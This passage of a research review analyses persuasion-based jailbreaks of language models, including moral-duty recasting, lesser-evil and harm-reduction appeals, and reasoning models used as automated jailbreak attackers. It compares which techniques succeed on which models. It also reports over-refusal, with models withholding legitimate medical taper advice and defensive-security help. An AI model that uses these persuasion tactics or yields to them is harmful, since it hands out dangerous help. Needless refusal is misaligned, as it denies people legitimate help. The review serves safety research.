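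Moral arguments also had no special advantage in a test that used instructions instead of debate. In *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, Singh (2026) had models choose what to do in 30 invented scenarios after a prompt assigned them a persona meant to weaken their ethics. Each choice received a score from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google, scored 0.048 without a persona. A persona that argued from consequences raised the score to 0.212, hardly more than a blunt order to ignore ethics did (0.201). Role-play as a fictional character raised it the most (0.265), and a persona that inverted right and wrong in a dilemma raised it the least (0.145). With so few scenarios, the smaller differences may be noise. The persona prompts were also meant to elicit bad choices, not harmful information.

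Agreeing that a harmful act is justified is different from helping someone carry it out. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) studied agreement by asking six models to rate how acceptable it is to harm one person directly to benefit many, first alone and then after discussion with one or two copies of themselves. All six became more approving after discussion, although GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. A TRIAL conversation with GLM-4-Plus on both sides is roughly this kind of discussion, so it may have added a similar effect.

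People also become more utilitarian in groups, and earlier research traced this to greater attention to outcomes. Keshmirian and colleagues found a different pattern in models, which tended either to give less weight to moral rules or to treat everyone's interests more equally. If the same is true in jailbreak conversations, a model could accept the lesser evil without weighing the two evils more carefully. But the models only gave ratings and were never asked for help with anything, so the experiment can't show whether a more approving model would also have provided operational content.

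### Harmful requests recast as duties

A person can also argue that helping is right in itself, whatever the consequences of refusing. *Moral Combat* (Khorramrouz, Wang and Levy, October 2026) tests this kind of appeal. It draws on moral foundations theory, which holds that people's moral judgements grow out of six basic concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. The researchers' automated system took harmful requests that models had refused and recast each one as a duty under one of these concerns. It also had the models write essays on historical cases in which people had justified something similar.

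The experiment tested 219 requests from AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench on five models: GPT-4.1, Llama-4 Maverick, DeepSeek-V3.1, Grok-3 and Phi-4. Bare requests succeeded 10% of the time on Grok-3 and never on the other four. In a single trial, the full system succeeded on 66% of the 50 AdvBench requests against GPT-4.1 and 90% against Llama-4. Rates were lower on JailbreakBench (63% for GPT-4.1 and 87% for Llama-4) and HarmBench (58% and 74%).

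Repeating the whole process raised the attack's success rate against GPT-4.1 on AdvBench from 66% to 86% after three trials and 92% after five. Repetition alone could account for the increase, since five independent trials, each with a 66% chance of success, would succeed at least once on 99.5% of requests. The actual figure is lower because GPT-4.1 refused four requests in every trial. These concerned homemade explosives, manipulating someone into suicide, child sexual abuse material and illegal firearms. It complied with 17 requests in all five trials and with the other 29 in only some. Khorramrouz and colleagues did not repeat the bare requests five times for comparison.

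### Which duties the system chose

About 70% of the justifications in *Moral Combat* appealed to liberty (resistance to domination) or authority (respect for hierarchy and tradition). The other four concerns made up the rest, including care, the concern about suffering, which is closest to a lesser-evil appeal. *Moral Combat* therefore mostly tests moral arguments other than lesser-evil ones. Its appeals to authority also overlap with the social pressure that the Wharton group studied.

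The 70% figure reflects only what the system selected. For each request, a model rated how plausibly each concern could justify it, and the system used the highest-rated one. Khorramrouz and colleagues don't report success rates by concern, so liberty could have been the most or the least effective justification.

They suggest that models may be easier to sway through concerns that the models themselves give little weight. On a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 5, the five models averaged between 3.6 and 4.6 for care and between 2.2 and 3.4 for authority, which fits the idea. But four of the five gave sanctity even less weight than authority, and sanctity was not one of the dominant choices. The questionnaire doesn't measure liberty. Perhaps most of these requests were easier to justify by appealing to freedom or official approval than to purity.

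### Who wrote the answers

The most serious weakness of *Moral Combat* is that DeepSeek-R1, not the target model, wrote every final answer used to calculate the success rates. DeepSeek-R1 received the original request, the target's reply to the recast version, and the historical essays, and was told to answer the original request without refusals or caveats. The success rate is the share of these final answers that judge models did not classify as refusals. Human raters agreed well with the judges about which answers were refusals, but they were also rating DeepSeek-R1's text.

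If GPT-4.1 writes something cautious and DeepSeek-R1 fills in what is missing, the help came from DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1 has not been jailbroken. An experimenter could test how much this matters by giving DeepSeek-R1 the same instructions and the original request, without any output from a target model. The paper does not include this test, and its bare-request baseline does not involve DeepSeek-R1.

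Khorramrouz and colleagues report how the targets' output scored before DeepSeek-R1 took over. GPT-4.1 rated each document from 1 to 10 for how fully it met the original request. Scores of 1 and 2 mean a refusal or an irrelevant reply, 3 to 6 a partial answer, and 7 or more a complete one. Only the average scores are available, but they limit how large the share of complete replies can be. Every reply scores at least 1 and a complete one at least 7, so if a share x of the replies are complete, the average is at least 1 + 6x, and x can be at most (average − 1) ÷ 6.

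| Target model | Requests with a final answer in at least one of five trials | Requests with a final answer in all five | Average score of the target's own reply | Largest possible share of complete replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100% | 66% | 7.12 | 100% |
| Grok-3 | 100% | 58% | 6.78 | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 34% | 5.70 | 78% |
| Llama-4 | 100% | 68% | 4.24 | 54% |
| Phi-4 | 98% | 62% | 2.60 | 27% |

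The recast requests seem to have worked as real jailbreaks on DeepSeek-V3.1 and Grok-3, since the typical reply was complete or close to it. GPT-4.1's average would also fit its 66% success rate. If it gave complete answers scoring 8 to two-thirds of requests and refusals scoring 1 to the rest, it would average 5.7.

The figures for Llama-4 and Phi-4 are harder to reconcile with the headline result. Llama-4 has a single-trial success rate of 90%, yet at most 54% of its replies can have been complete. Phi-4's average score is nearly in the range for refusals, yet the system counted it as jailbroken in all five trials on 62% of requests. A reply can count as a success without being complete, which explains some of the gap, but DeepSeek-R1 probably explains much of it.

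The ranking of the models also changes. GPT-4.1 looks the most resistant by the final answers, but its own replies disclosed more than those of Llama-4 or Phi-4. The historical essays narrow that difference, because Llama-4's essays averaged 4.46 and GPT-4.1's averaged 1.80.

Recasting a request sometimes changed what it asked for. In the paper's examples, a request to explain how to commit mail fraud became one about identifying and preventing it, and a request to promote animal cruelty became one to write against it. DeepSeek-R1 then has to turn a text about prevention back into what the original request asked for. These examples come from a subset that Khorramrouz and colleagues selected as counter-intuitive, so they may not be typical.

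DeepSeek-R1 also produced some successful answers without using the recast reply. The success rate was 82.6% when at least one sentence in the final answer came from that reply, and 31.5% when none did. Some of the successful answers in the second group will have drawn on the target's historical essays, and the rest can only have come from DeepSeek-R1 itself.

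## What is known about "it will happen anyway, so make it safer"

No published experiment appears to have tested a harm-reduction or counterfactual appeal as a separate condition. Preprints on requests about drugs, self-harm, medicine and cybersecurity vary many other things, but none seems to compare the same harmful request with and without the claim that the act will happen anyway. Such a test might exist in medical journals or in system cards, the reports on abilities and risks that developers publish with new models. The one-sentence dilemmas that Liu and colleagues tested come closest, but those are lesser-evil appeals. How much a harm-reduction appeal increases compliance is therefore unknown, and the available clues come from experiments with other aims.

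### Questions from people who use drugs

Wang, Diao and colleagues (2025) put 2,160 harm-reduction questions to 11 models in *HRIPBench*. About three-quarters of the questions ask whether something is safe, such as driving after taking a particular drug. The rest ask about amounts, timings, or the risk of mixing two drugs. For the yes-or-no questions, the instructions told the model that the questions were about harm reduction. Overall response rates ranged from 88.5% to 100%.

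These rates show that most models do not treat the whole subject as forbidden. The experiment had no condition without the instructions, so it can't show whether mentioning harm reduction made the models more willing to answer. The questions were also legitimate, so answering them is not a jailbreak.

In a second condition, the models also received passages from harm-reduction guides. Response rates rose by less than one percentage point on three models and fell on eight, including from 96.4% to 59.1% on Qwen-3-32B. This suggests that the passages did not generally make models more willing to answer. However, the measure counts only replies in the required format, so some of the missing responses may have been badly formatted answers rather than refusals.

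The claim that a model's help will make an act safer is true only if its advice is right. GPT-4.1 answered 88% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, or 93% with the passages. *Lived Experience Not Found* (Chandra, Sriraman and colleagues, 2024) found a larger shortfall in a different kind of harm reduction, helping people cope with side effects of psychiatric medication. The best of nine models scored 71% for agreement with the strategies a doctor suggested. Neither benchmark varied the user's argument, so neither shows whether an argument changes what a model will say.

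### Tests in medicine

Medical robustness tests vary how a request is presented, but not whether it includes the argument that the harm will happen anyway. *CARES* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains 18,000 medical prompts at four levels of harm, from harmless to severe. Requests were made directly, in vague or indirect wording, with key words disguised, or as role-play. Models did worse on the rewritten prompts, and the indirect and role-play versions got past refusals most often.

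None of the four styles includes an argument that helping would reduce harm. The indirect style can also change the request itself. In one example, a question about how to overbill insurers without getting caught became a question about practices that might inflate claims unintentionally. The results show that presentation affects how models respond, but a harm-reduction appeal could have a much larger or much smaller effect.

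*IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) is closer to the situation in which people make such appeals. It has 60 clinical scenarios, including nine about harm reduction for people who cannot or will not use formal care. Twenty-two cases appear twice, once as a patient's question and once as a doctor's consultation.

In one case, a patient has ten days left of a prescribed sedative that is dangerous to stop suddenly, cannot get an appointment for six weeks, and asks for a schedule for reducing the dose. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give a schedule in all five replies, although each reply warned against stopping abruptly and listed danger signs. When a psychiatrist asked, all five replies included a schedule.

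The pills will run out whatever the model does, so "it will happen anyway" is true here if the patient is honest. The patient still did not get the taper schedule. But this is only one case, and a debatable one, because Gringras concedes in the reference answer that ten days is too short for a safe full taper.

Across eight closely examined pairs and five models, replies to patients covered 68.9% of the important actions that tend to clash with safety training, such as giving that schedule, while replies to doctors covered 82.0%, a gap of 13.1 points. The gap for other important actions was only 1.7 points, so the doctors' version got better answers mostly where safety training tends to interfere.

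The experiment can't show that the job title caused the gap, because the two versions also differ in wording, in at least one clinical detail and in whether a clinician is supervising the patient. The scoring is uncertain too. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the replies, including its own, and found a large gap in its own replies on the benchmark's broader measure of missing help. An independent judge model found almost no gap for Opus and a large one for Llama 4. Both versions of each case describe the same underlying danger, so the comparison is better evidence about the effect of who asks than about the effect of the argument they make.

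In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models posts in which people disclosed suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They kept the posts the same but varied two additions, a label saying what the post was about and a set of instructions from clinicians on how to respond. The label made models engage more but did not reliably make the replies safer. The clinicians' instructions reduced both refusals and risky replies.

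The people in these posts were disclosing distress rather than asking for methods of self-harm, and a refusal can leave them without support, so the study gives no jailbreak rate. It shows that a framing can make a model more willing to engage without making its reply safer, which matters for an argument based on safety.

### The same request with a stated purpose

Other experiments keep the request fixed and change the reason the user gives for it. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* includes a 2026 test of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, on 24 ambiguous requests, such as how to get into a locked phone. The model refused 62% of them with no reason, 33% with an innocent reason and 71% with a harmful one. It refused seven fewer requests with an innocent reason than with none.

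In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) found similar shifts in nine larger models. They used 45 questions that look harmless until the user states a malicious motive, and 440 that look harmful but become harmless in the right context. Models often answered the first kind when the motive was benign and refused in various ways when it was malicious. They refused the second kind more often to start with, but the motive still changed how they responded.

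Stated purposes clearly can affect refusals, but an innocent purpose differs from a harm-reduction appeal. If the user owns the phone, there is no victim. Someone who says that people will take a dangerous drug anyway concedes the danger and asks the model to help despite it. A model could respond sensibly to the claim of ownership and still ignore the harm-reduction appeal.

A stated purpose can also mislead a model. In *'For Argument's Sake, Show Me How to Harm Myself!'*, Schoene and Canca (2025) tested six chatbots with a user who disclosed an intent to self-harm and then claimed an academic interest. They report that some of the chatbots then gave harmful information, but the study had no comparison condition.

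### When giving a good reason backfires

Harm-reduction appeals often include a claim about the user's work, and in two studies such claims were associated with more refusals. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 conversations from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate. The three models, all from 2024, refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorization or the competition and 11.6% of those that did not.

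Students may have mentioned their authorization mainly when a request sounded dangerous, which would produce this difference even if the statement had no effect. Campbell and colleagues therefore reran the prompts without the statements, and the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. This is better evidence, but the numbers are small. The overall refusal rate of 12.2% implies that only about 135 conversations contained such a statement, so the fall amounts to about 11 replies. The paper also describes rewording prompts that models had refused. If the researchers reran only those, models would probably have answered some of them on a second try without any change.

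The study's most striking result is that the refusal rate was 50% for prompts that contained both an authorization claim and words associated with attacks, compared with 28.7% for prompts with the words alone. By the same arithmetic, the 50% comes from only about ten conversations.

Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*. They gave four small models 1,000 harmless requests that sound harmful, with and without an opening sentence in which the user claimed to be a defence lawyer or counsel at a supreme court. Both claims significantly increased refusals on three of the models. The fourth, Qwen 3, rarely refused anything. On two models, the legal roles caused more refusals than a sentence stating that the usual restrictions did not apply.

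The effect was sometimes very large. Asked to extract information from paragraphs of real court judgments, Llama 3.1 8B refused 18.8% of the English paragraphs without the supreme-court claim and 69.0% with it. All of these were over-refusals, meaning refusals of harmless requests. The baseline had no added sentence, so the test does not separate the effect of the legal role from the effect of adding any sentence. The results also come from small models, and larger ones may handle such claims better.

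These findings are the opposite of Gringras's, in which doctors got more help than patients. The requests, models and wording all differed, and any of these differences could explain the conflict. Even the direction of the effect is therefore uncertain for harm-reduction appeals. An outreach worker who explains their job and their reasons might get more or less help than someone who just asks.

### The hint about availability

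The best clue about counterfactual appeals comes from the Wharton control prompt that mentioned university courses. It got 57% compliance, compared with 47% for what was apparently the plain question.

But the published example also casts the model as a chemistry student and asks how the model would approach the task instead of how to do it.

The student role probably doesn't explain the increase by itself. In Meincke and colleagues' example for liking, the control prompt has the same role but says the user is writing because the model has discussed such procedures before. Compliance with that control was only 19%. If the examples are typical, something other than the role accounts for most of the 38-point difference between the two controls.

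That leaves the mention of courses and the change in the question. Asking how someone would approach a task invites an outline. The headline rates include partial answers, so some of the extra compliance may be outlines. Separate rates for partial and full answers to each prompt would help settle this.

If the mention of courses did raise compliance, the reason may be that a subject taught at universities sounds respectable and a student has an ordinary reason to ask about it, rather than that the information is available elsewhere. The persuasive version added that students often look for different ways to do the synthesis, and compliance rose to 76%. That addition makes the question seem normal more than it suggests other places to find the answer. Neither version included the argument that the model's help would make no difference.

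### When a safer answer is not a jailbreak

*Harm Reduction Issues*, an introduction for people who use drugs and those who work with them, describes the aim of harm reduction as reducing the risk of HIV, hepatitis C, overdose and other harms. Someone with that aim needs to know the danger signs and precautions, but rarely needs to know how to make the drugs.

An experiment that counts any answer as a success can show a large effect where there is hardly any. Suppose a model gives production steps in 10 of 100 conversations when the user simply asks for them. When the user adds a harm-reduction appeal, it gives the steps in 12 of 100 and only safety advice in another 40. Counting every answer puts compliance at 52%, a rise of 42 points, but the appeal raised compliance with the original request by only two points.

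This kind of error is easy to make. *FORCE* (2025), a paper on attacks that use images, includes a GPT-5 reply among its examples of harmful conversations. The reply contains "general, harm-reduction info" about cannabis, including advice to check that it is legal where the user lives and a warning against driving. Some raters might object because it also discusses how much to take, but much of the reply is the kind of advice a health service would give.

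Scoring rules also differ in how they treat cautious replies. Chen and colleagues sort replies into acceptance, caution and refusal. Their accuracy measure counts caution as refusal, but their safety score gives a cautious reply to a severely harmful request zero points, the same as full acceptance. A model that responded to a harm-reduction appeal with warnings alone could look safe on one measure and unsafe on the other.

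Some newer scoring rules are more precise. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports an "actionable harm rate", which counts only replies with concrete, step-by-step guidance that someone could use to cause harm. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) uses a separate checklist for each prompt. For a prompt that presses models to endorse hallucinogens, the checklist exempts warnings, neutral education and refusals that explain the dangers. Another item covers models that concede part of the user's argument. Two of the 11 models did so without endorsing drug use, and a single yes-or-no score would not distinguish this from a detailed harmful answer.

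Warnings don't make harmful content safe. Under the rules of *WildSEEK* (2026), a reply fails if it leaves a harmful person measurably closer to their goal, even if it includes a token instruction to use the information responsibly. Amounts are the hardest case because a scorer has to know what they are for. About a sixth of the questions in *HRIPBench* ask for amounts or timings, because people need them to avoid an overdose, but *WildSEEK* lists specific lethal doses among the details that make a reply harmful.

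Whether a reply is safe can also depend on the user's circumstances. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) used a judge model to rate the safety of health and financial advice from 1 to 7. The same replies scored about 5 when the judge was told nothing about the user and about 3 when it was told that the user was highly vulnerable. The ratings were not checked against human experts on a large scale, but the pattern held for three models in both subjects. Advice that makes drug use safer for one person may be dangerous for someone with a medical condition they haven't mentioned.

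### An experiment that would measure the effect

A direct test would start with harmful requests to which the argument plausibly applies, where someone could get hurt by doing the thing badly. A pilot would drop requests that models always or never grant. Each remaining request would then appear in seven conditions, always in a new conversation:

| Condition | What the user says |
| --- | --- |
| Bare | The core request and nothing else |
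| Neutral | The core request, with text of similar length, tone and subject that gives no reason to help |
| Harm reduction | The core request, with the claim that the act will happen anyway and that help would make it safer |
| Lesser evil | The core request, with the claim that refusing would cause a separate and greater harm |
| Counterfactual | The core request, with the claim that the information is available elsewhere, so help changes nothing |
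| Authority | The core request, with a claim about who the user is and no argument about consequences |
| Safety only | A request for danger signs and precautions, without the core request |

Comparing the harm-reduction condition with the bare one would show how much an attacker gains, and comparing it with the neutral one would show how much of that gain comes from the argument itself. Adding the authority claim to some of the harm-reduction prompts would show whether the claim and the argument reinforce each other or whether a professional role makes the prompts less effective, as in the legal test.

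The safety-only condition would show what the model answers without persuasion. Jordan's models answered 263 of 265 requests every time when the requests were rewritten to ask for explanations, so the answer rate in this condition could be very high. If the harm-reduction appeal produced the same safety information and no extra production steps, it would have changed the subject without jailbreaking the model.

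Each reply would need separate scores for whether it gives the harmful content of the core request and whether it gives useful safety information. The judge should see the core request and the reply but not the harm-reduction argument. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) reports that a stated teaching purpose weakened judge models, and such an argument might do the same. If the judge became more lenient along with the target, the measured lift would be too high.

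Real users often make these arguments only after a refusal, so the experiment should also test them at that point. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026) tested eight models on 50 ambiguous cybersecurity requests. The models complied 57.8% of the time after an invented conversation in which they had refused earlier requests, 81.0% after one in which they had accepted them, and 75.3% with no earlier conversation. An appeal that raised compliance by ten points after a refusal could therefore still leave it lower than in a fresh conversation.

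The experiment would have to be large to detect a modest effect. For a standard test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the number of independent conversations per condition is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two compliance rates. Detecting a rise from 35% to 40% takes about 1,470 conversations in each condition.

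Conversations that reuse the same request are not independent, because an argument may work better on some requests than on others. If its effect varies between requests with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average over K requests has a standard error of at least 20 ÷ √K points. Detecting a five-point effect requires a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the experiment needs at least 126 different requests, however often it repeats each one. With 250 requests, 12 tries at each would be enough, or 3,000 conversations per condition. Jordan handled reused requests suitably, by calculating the effect for each request before averaging and by resampling whole requests to estimate the uncertainty.

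Comparing four kinds of argument with the neutral condition also requires a stricter significance threshold, because each extra comparison adds a chance of a false positive. A simple correction increases the number of conversations needed by about 40%. The seven conditions would then take about 30,000 conversations per model, less than a quarter of the 126,000 that the Wharton group ran across three models.

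## Which models yield most

Researchers would have to repeat such an experiment on every model they cared about, because models differ greatly in how often persuasion works on them. Three studies help show how much. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) had reasoning models try to persuade nine other models to give harmful answers. In *PsychJail*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to persuade four others and recorded which techniques worked on each. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) ran four kinds of automated attack against two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5.

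### The rates side by side

The table combines these with earlier studies that tested the same kind of framing on several models. It omits the Wharton study because that study's main figures are averages across three models.

| Study | Date | Framing | Attempts per request | Yielded most | Yielded least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zeng and colleagues | 2024 | Forty persuasion techniques | Up to 120 prompts | GPT-4, 88% | Claude 1 and Claude 2, 0% |
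| Chua and colleagues | 2025 | Lesser-evil dilemmas | One conversation, up to 6 messages | GLM-4-Plus, 87% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 14% |
| Hagendorff and colleagues | 2025 | Chosen by the attacking model | Four conversations of 10 turns | DeepSeek-V3, 90% | Claude 4 Sonnet, 3% |
| *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* | October 2025 | Cialdini's seven principles | 7 prompts | Vicuna, 72% | Llama 2, 28% |
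| Nogueira and colleagues | 2026 | Arguments for writing a false essay | One conversation, 5 replies | Claude Opus 4.7, about 51% | Grok 4.20 and Qwen3.5 combined, about 18% |
| Franco | June 2026 | Authority, role-play or hypotheticals | 1 prompt | Claude Opus 4.8, 3.7% | Claude Fable 5, 0.5% |
| Feng and colleagues | August 2026 | Techniques chosen by a trained attacker | One conversation, up to 5 messages | Mistral-7B, 95% | Gemma-2-9B, 81% |
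| Jordan | August 2026 | Door-in-the-face, with mild requests | Average over tries | Claude Opus 5, 66% | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 2% |
| Khorramrouz and colleagues | October 2026 | Appeals to moral duty | 5 trials | DeepSeek-V3.1, Grok-3 and Llama-4, 100% | GPT-4.1, 92% |

The rates are useful mainly for comparing models within a row. Opus 5's 66% comes from Jordan, who asked for critical opinions about institutions, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 14% comes from Chua and colleagues, who used requests that a model should refuse. The 100% for three models in the last row counts answers that DeepSeek-R1 wrote.

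Even the same attack on the same model can give very different success rates. Using ActorAttack against Llama-3.1-8B, Chua and colleagues succeeded on 28 of the 100 JailbreakBench requests, while Feng and colleagues succeeded on 56% of the 55 they used. The choice of requests can explain at most part of the difference, because even if all 28 of Chua and colleagues' successes had been among those 55, their rate would have been 51%. The two groups also used different judges and may have run the attack with different settings.

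### Reasoning models as attackers

Hagendorff and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B as attackers. Each got a general instruction to jailbreak the target model and one of 70 harmful requests, then held a ten-turn conversation with the target without further help. Three judge models scored every reply from 0 to 5. A request counted as a success only if a reply scored 5, meaning that it gave guidance detailed enough for a layperson to follow.

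The headline attack success rate is 97.14%, or 68 of the 70 requests. It counts a request if any attacker got a top-scoring reply from any target, so each request had 36 conversations and about 360 replies in which to succeed. It therefore says very little about any particular model. The rates for individual targets are more informative:

| Target model | Requests with a top-scoring reply |
| --- | --- |
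| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% |
| Qwen3 30B | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 61% |
| o4-mini | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 3% |

As a control, the researchers sent each target the bare requests. DeepSeek-V3 gave the most top-scoring answers, on 3 of 70 requests, or about 4%. Its rate was 86 points higher in the conversations, but those also allowed about 40 replies per request instead of one. If every bare request had that same 4% chance of success, 40 independent tries would succeed on about 83% of them. The true figure is probably much lower, but a control with one try per request can't show how much of the 86-point increase came from persuasion.

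Results also depended heavily on the attacking model. DeepSeek-R1 got a top-scoring reply from at least one target on 90% of requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3 235B on only 13%. Qwen3 often revealed its tactics, or lost track of its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. The nine targets would have seemed fairly safe if tested with Qwen3 alone.

The attackers mostly used strategies suggested in their instructions. The three most common were flattery, an educational or research pretext, and a hypothetical situation. None of these is an argument about consequences, so the rates don't measure how well harm-reduction or lesser-evil appeals work.

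Across all targets, 7.89% of replies about cybercrime got the highest harm score, compared with 2.31% of replies about drugs, the lowest of the seven subjects. These are shares of all replies, including refusals and small talk, not of requests. They also depend on what the attacking model did after it succeeded. Grok 3 Mini kept sending further requests, which added top-scoring replies, while DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini usually stopped. Harm-reduction appeals fit drugs better than the other subjects, but the low figure for drugs doesn't show how well such an appeal would work.

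### Profiles of individual models

Two studies compare how vulnerable each model is to different kinds of persuasion. *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks* tests six open models on the 520 requests in AdvBench. An uncensored model reworded each request seven times, once for each of Cialdini's principles, and a request counted as a success if any version worked.

| Model | Bare request | Best of seven versions | Increase (points) | Most that seven bare tries could reach |
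| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna | 19.4% | 71.7% | +52 | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.4% | 66.0% | +45 | 81% |
| Llama 3 | 20.0% | 45.8% | +26 | 79% |
| Gemma 3 | 2.1% | 30.4% | +28 | 14% |
| Phi-4 | 0.8% | 29.4% | +29 | 5% |
| Llama 2 | 1.5% | 27.7% | +26 | 10% |

The last column is calculated as if seven tries at the bare request were independent, which gives an upper limit on the effect of repetition. Repetition could in principle explain the whole increase on Vicuna, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3, but not on the other three models, so the rewording must have helped there, though the test had no matched control.

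The paper's reported gains of 56% to 97% are the increase in each model's rate divided by its persuasive rate, not percentage points. This makes Phi-4 (97%) look more affected than Vicuna (73%), although Vicuna's rate rose by almost twice as many points.

The ranking of the models also depends on the scoring method. Jailbreaks have a higher success rate on Llama 3 than on Gemma 3, but a judge model found less harmful information in Llama 3's responses to the persuasive prompts. On a scale from 0 to 1, Llama 3 averaged 0.079 and Gemma 3 averaged 0.275. Llama 3 may have avoided the usual refusal phrases while saying little of use.

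The same experiment includes logical appeal, the broad technique closest to the three appeals. Its success rate ranged from 31% of requests on Llama 2 to 72.5% on DeepSeek-R1, and it beat the best of the seven Cialdini versions on four of the six models.

Each model's "fingerprint" ranks the seven principles by how much harmful information they produced. Authority came first on Gemma 3 and Phi-4 but last on Llama 3, while unity came first on DeepSeek-R1. Reciprocity came last on every model except Llama 3. These differences might not hold with another set of prompts, because one model generated all the prompts and the Wharton group found that a principle's effect varies widely with its wording.

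Feng and colleagues trained an attacker model with three billion parameters to choose among forty persuasion techniques, apparently the list that Zeng and colleagues published, and to adapt to the target's latest reply. They trained a separate attacker against each of four small open models and tested each one on 543 requests.

| Target model | After one message | After three | After five | After five, attacker trained on Mistral-7B |
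| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | 63% | 94% | 95% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 93% | 93% | 85% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 80% | 81% | 44% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 64% | 81% | 81% | 42% |

The first two columns of rates pool all the requests, and the last two average the three benchmarks equally, but the choice of method makes little difference. Mistral had the lowest rate after one message and the highest after five, so even within one study the ranking can depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. It also depends on the attacker's training, since Llama and Gemma look about half as vulnerable to the attacker trained on Mistral.

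The average success rate was 87.3%. TROJail, a method that also trains an attacker over whole conversations but has no list of persuasion techniques, reached 86.2%. The 1.1-point gap suggests that such a list adds little once an attacker has been trained on many conversations.

The profiles are based on how often each technique succeeded when the attacker used it. On Llama, logical appeal worked 53% of the time, storytelling 38% and shared values 2%. On Qwen, storytelling worked 63% of the time, logical appeal 47% and evidence-based persuasion 34%. Storytelling was also Gemma's main weakness, at 47%. Mistral had the widest range and was the only model on which techniques based on commitment or relationships made up more than a few percent of the successes.

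They measured the breadth of each profile with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p(c) × log₂ p(c)

where p(c) is the share of successful conversations in which technique c produced the first success. If n techniques were equally common, H would be log₂ n. Gemma's 1.08 bits is therefore equivalent to about 2.1 equally common techniques, and Mistral's 1.78 bits to about 3.4. Only the difference between Gemma and the other three models is statistically clear.

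These profiles don't show what would happen if each technique were used equally often, because the attackers chose their own techniques and never tried 13 of the 40. Techniques used in later messages also look weaker than they are, because they were used on requests where an earlier technique had already failed. Feng and colleagues acknowledge these problems and call their psychological descriptions of the models, such as "rationalist" for Llama, a conjecture. They propose assigning techniques at random at the same point in a conversation, which would be a much better test.

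### Are more capable models easier to persuade?

Zeng and colleagues suggested in 2024 that newer models might be more vulnerable, because GPT-4 complied slightly more often than GPT-3.5 in early attempts. Later evidence is mixed, sometimes within one study. When Chua and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, lesser-evil dilemmas worked better on each newer model, but a logical appeal made in a single message worked best on GPT-3.5, the oldest.

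In Jordan's results, the door-in-the-face technique had opposite effects on models from different developers, and even on models from the same developer. It raised compliance on Anthropic's Opus 5 and lowered it on the smaller Haiku 4.5. At both OpenAI and Google, compliance fell by more than 15 points on the larger model and barely changed on the smaller one.

Training probably matters more than capability. Anthropic (2026) reports on its Transparency Hub how often recent Claude models refused 61 harmful coding requests, each tried ten times. Haiku 5.5, a small model, refused 84.3% of the time, compared with 81.0% for the more capable Opus 5.5 and 88.5% for Mythos 5.1. Those gaps are much smaller than the improvement over Haiku 4.5, which refused 66.6% of the time. Judging by the published description, most of these requests included no persuasion. But Haiku 5.5 also did best in a test where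 a simulated user pressed the model over several messages to help break election rules. It responded appropriately throughout 99% of those conversations, up from 93% for Haiku 4.5.

Other comparisons count against the 2024 suggestion. Fable 5 is more capable than Opus 4.8 but yielded to persuasion much less often in Franco's tests. Anthropic says in its system card for Sonnet 5 that the model is less well aligned overall than the more capable Opus and Mythos models. But newer models are not always more robust. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 Instant did worse than GPT-5.1 Instant on a set of known jailbreaks, although grading errors explained some of the drop.

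### Does reasoning protect a model?

A model that reasons before it answers may detect what the user is doing. One model tested by the Wharton group, for example, wrote that the user was trying to flatter it. Results from Hagendorff and colleagues are partly consistent with reasoning being protective. OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, yielded on 34% of requests, compared with 61% for GPT-4o. But Gemini 2.5 Flash, which also reasons, yielded on 71%, more than twice the rate for Llama 3.1 70B, which does not.

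Several reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, also gave in to lesser-evil dilemmas fairly often, though Kimi K2 Thinking rarely did.

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of reasoning, because the models also differ in size, age and safety training. OpenAI, for example, found that the reasoning version of GPT-5.2 resisted known jailbreaks better than its predecessor, while the version built for quick answers resisted them less well than its predecessor. Both results compare a newer model with an older one, so they don't show what reasoning itself contributes. A clean test would give the same model the same arguments with reasoning on and off.

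### Do Claude models resist best?

Claude models yielded least in the first three studies in the table. The clearest result is from Hagendorff and colleagues, whose four persuasive attackers got a top-scoring reply from Claude 4 Sonnet on 2 of 70 requests and from the next most resistant model on 23.

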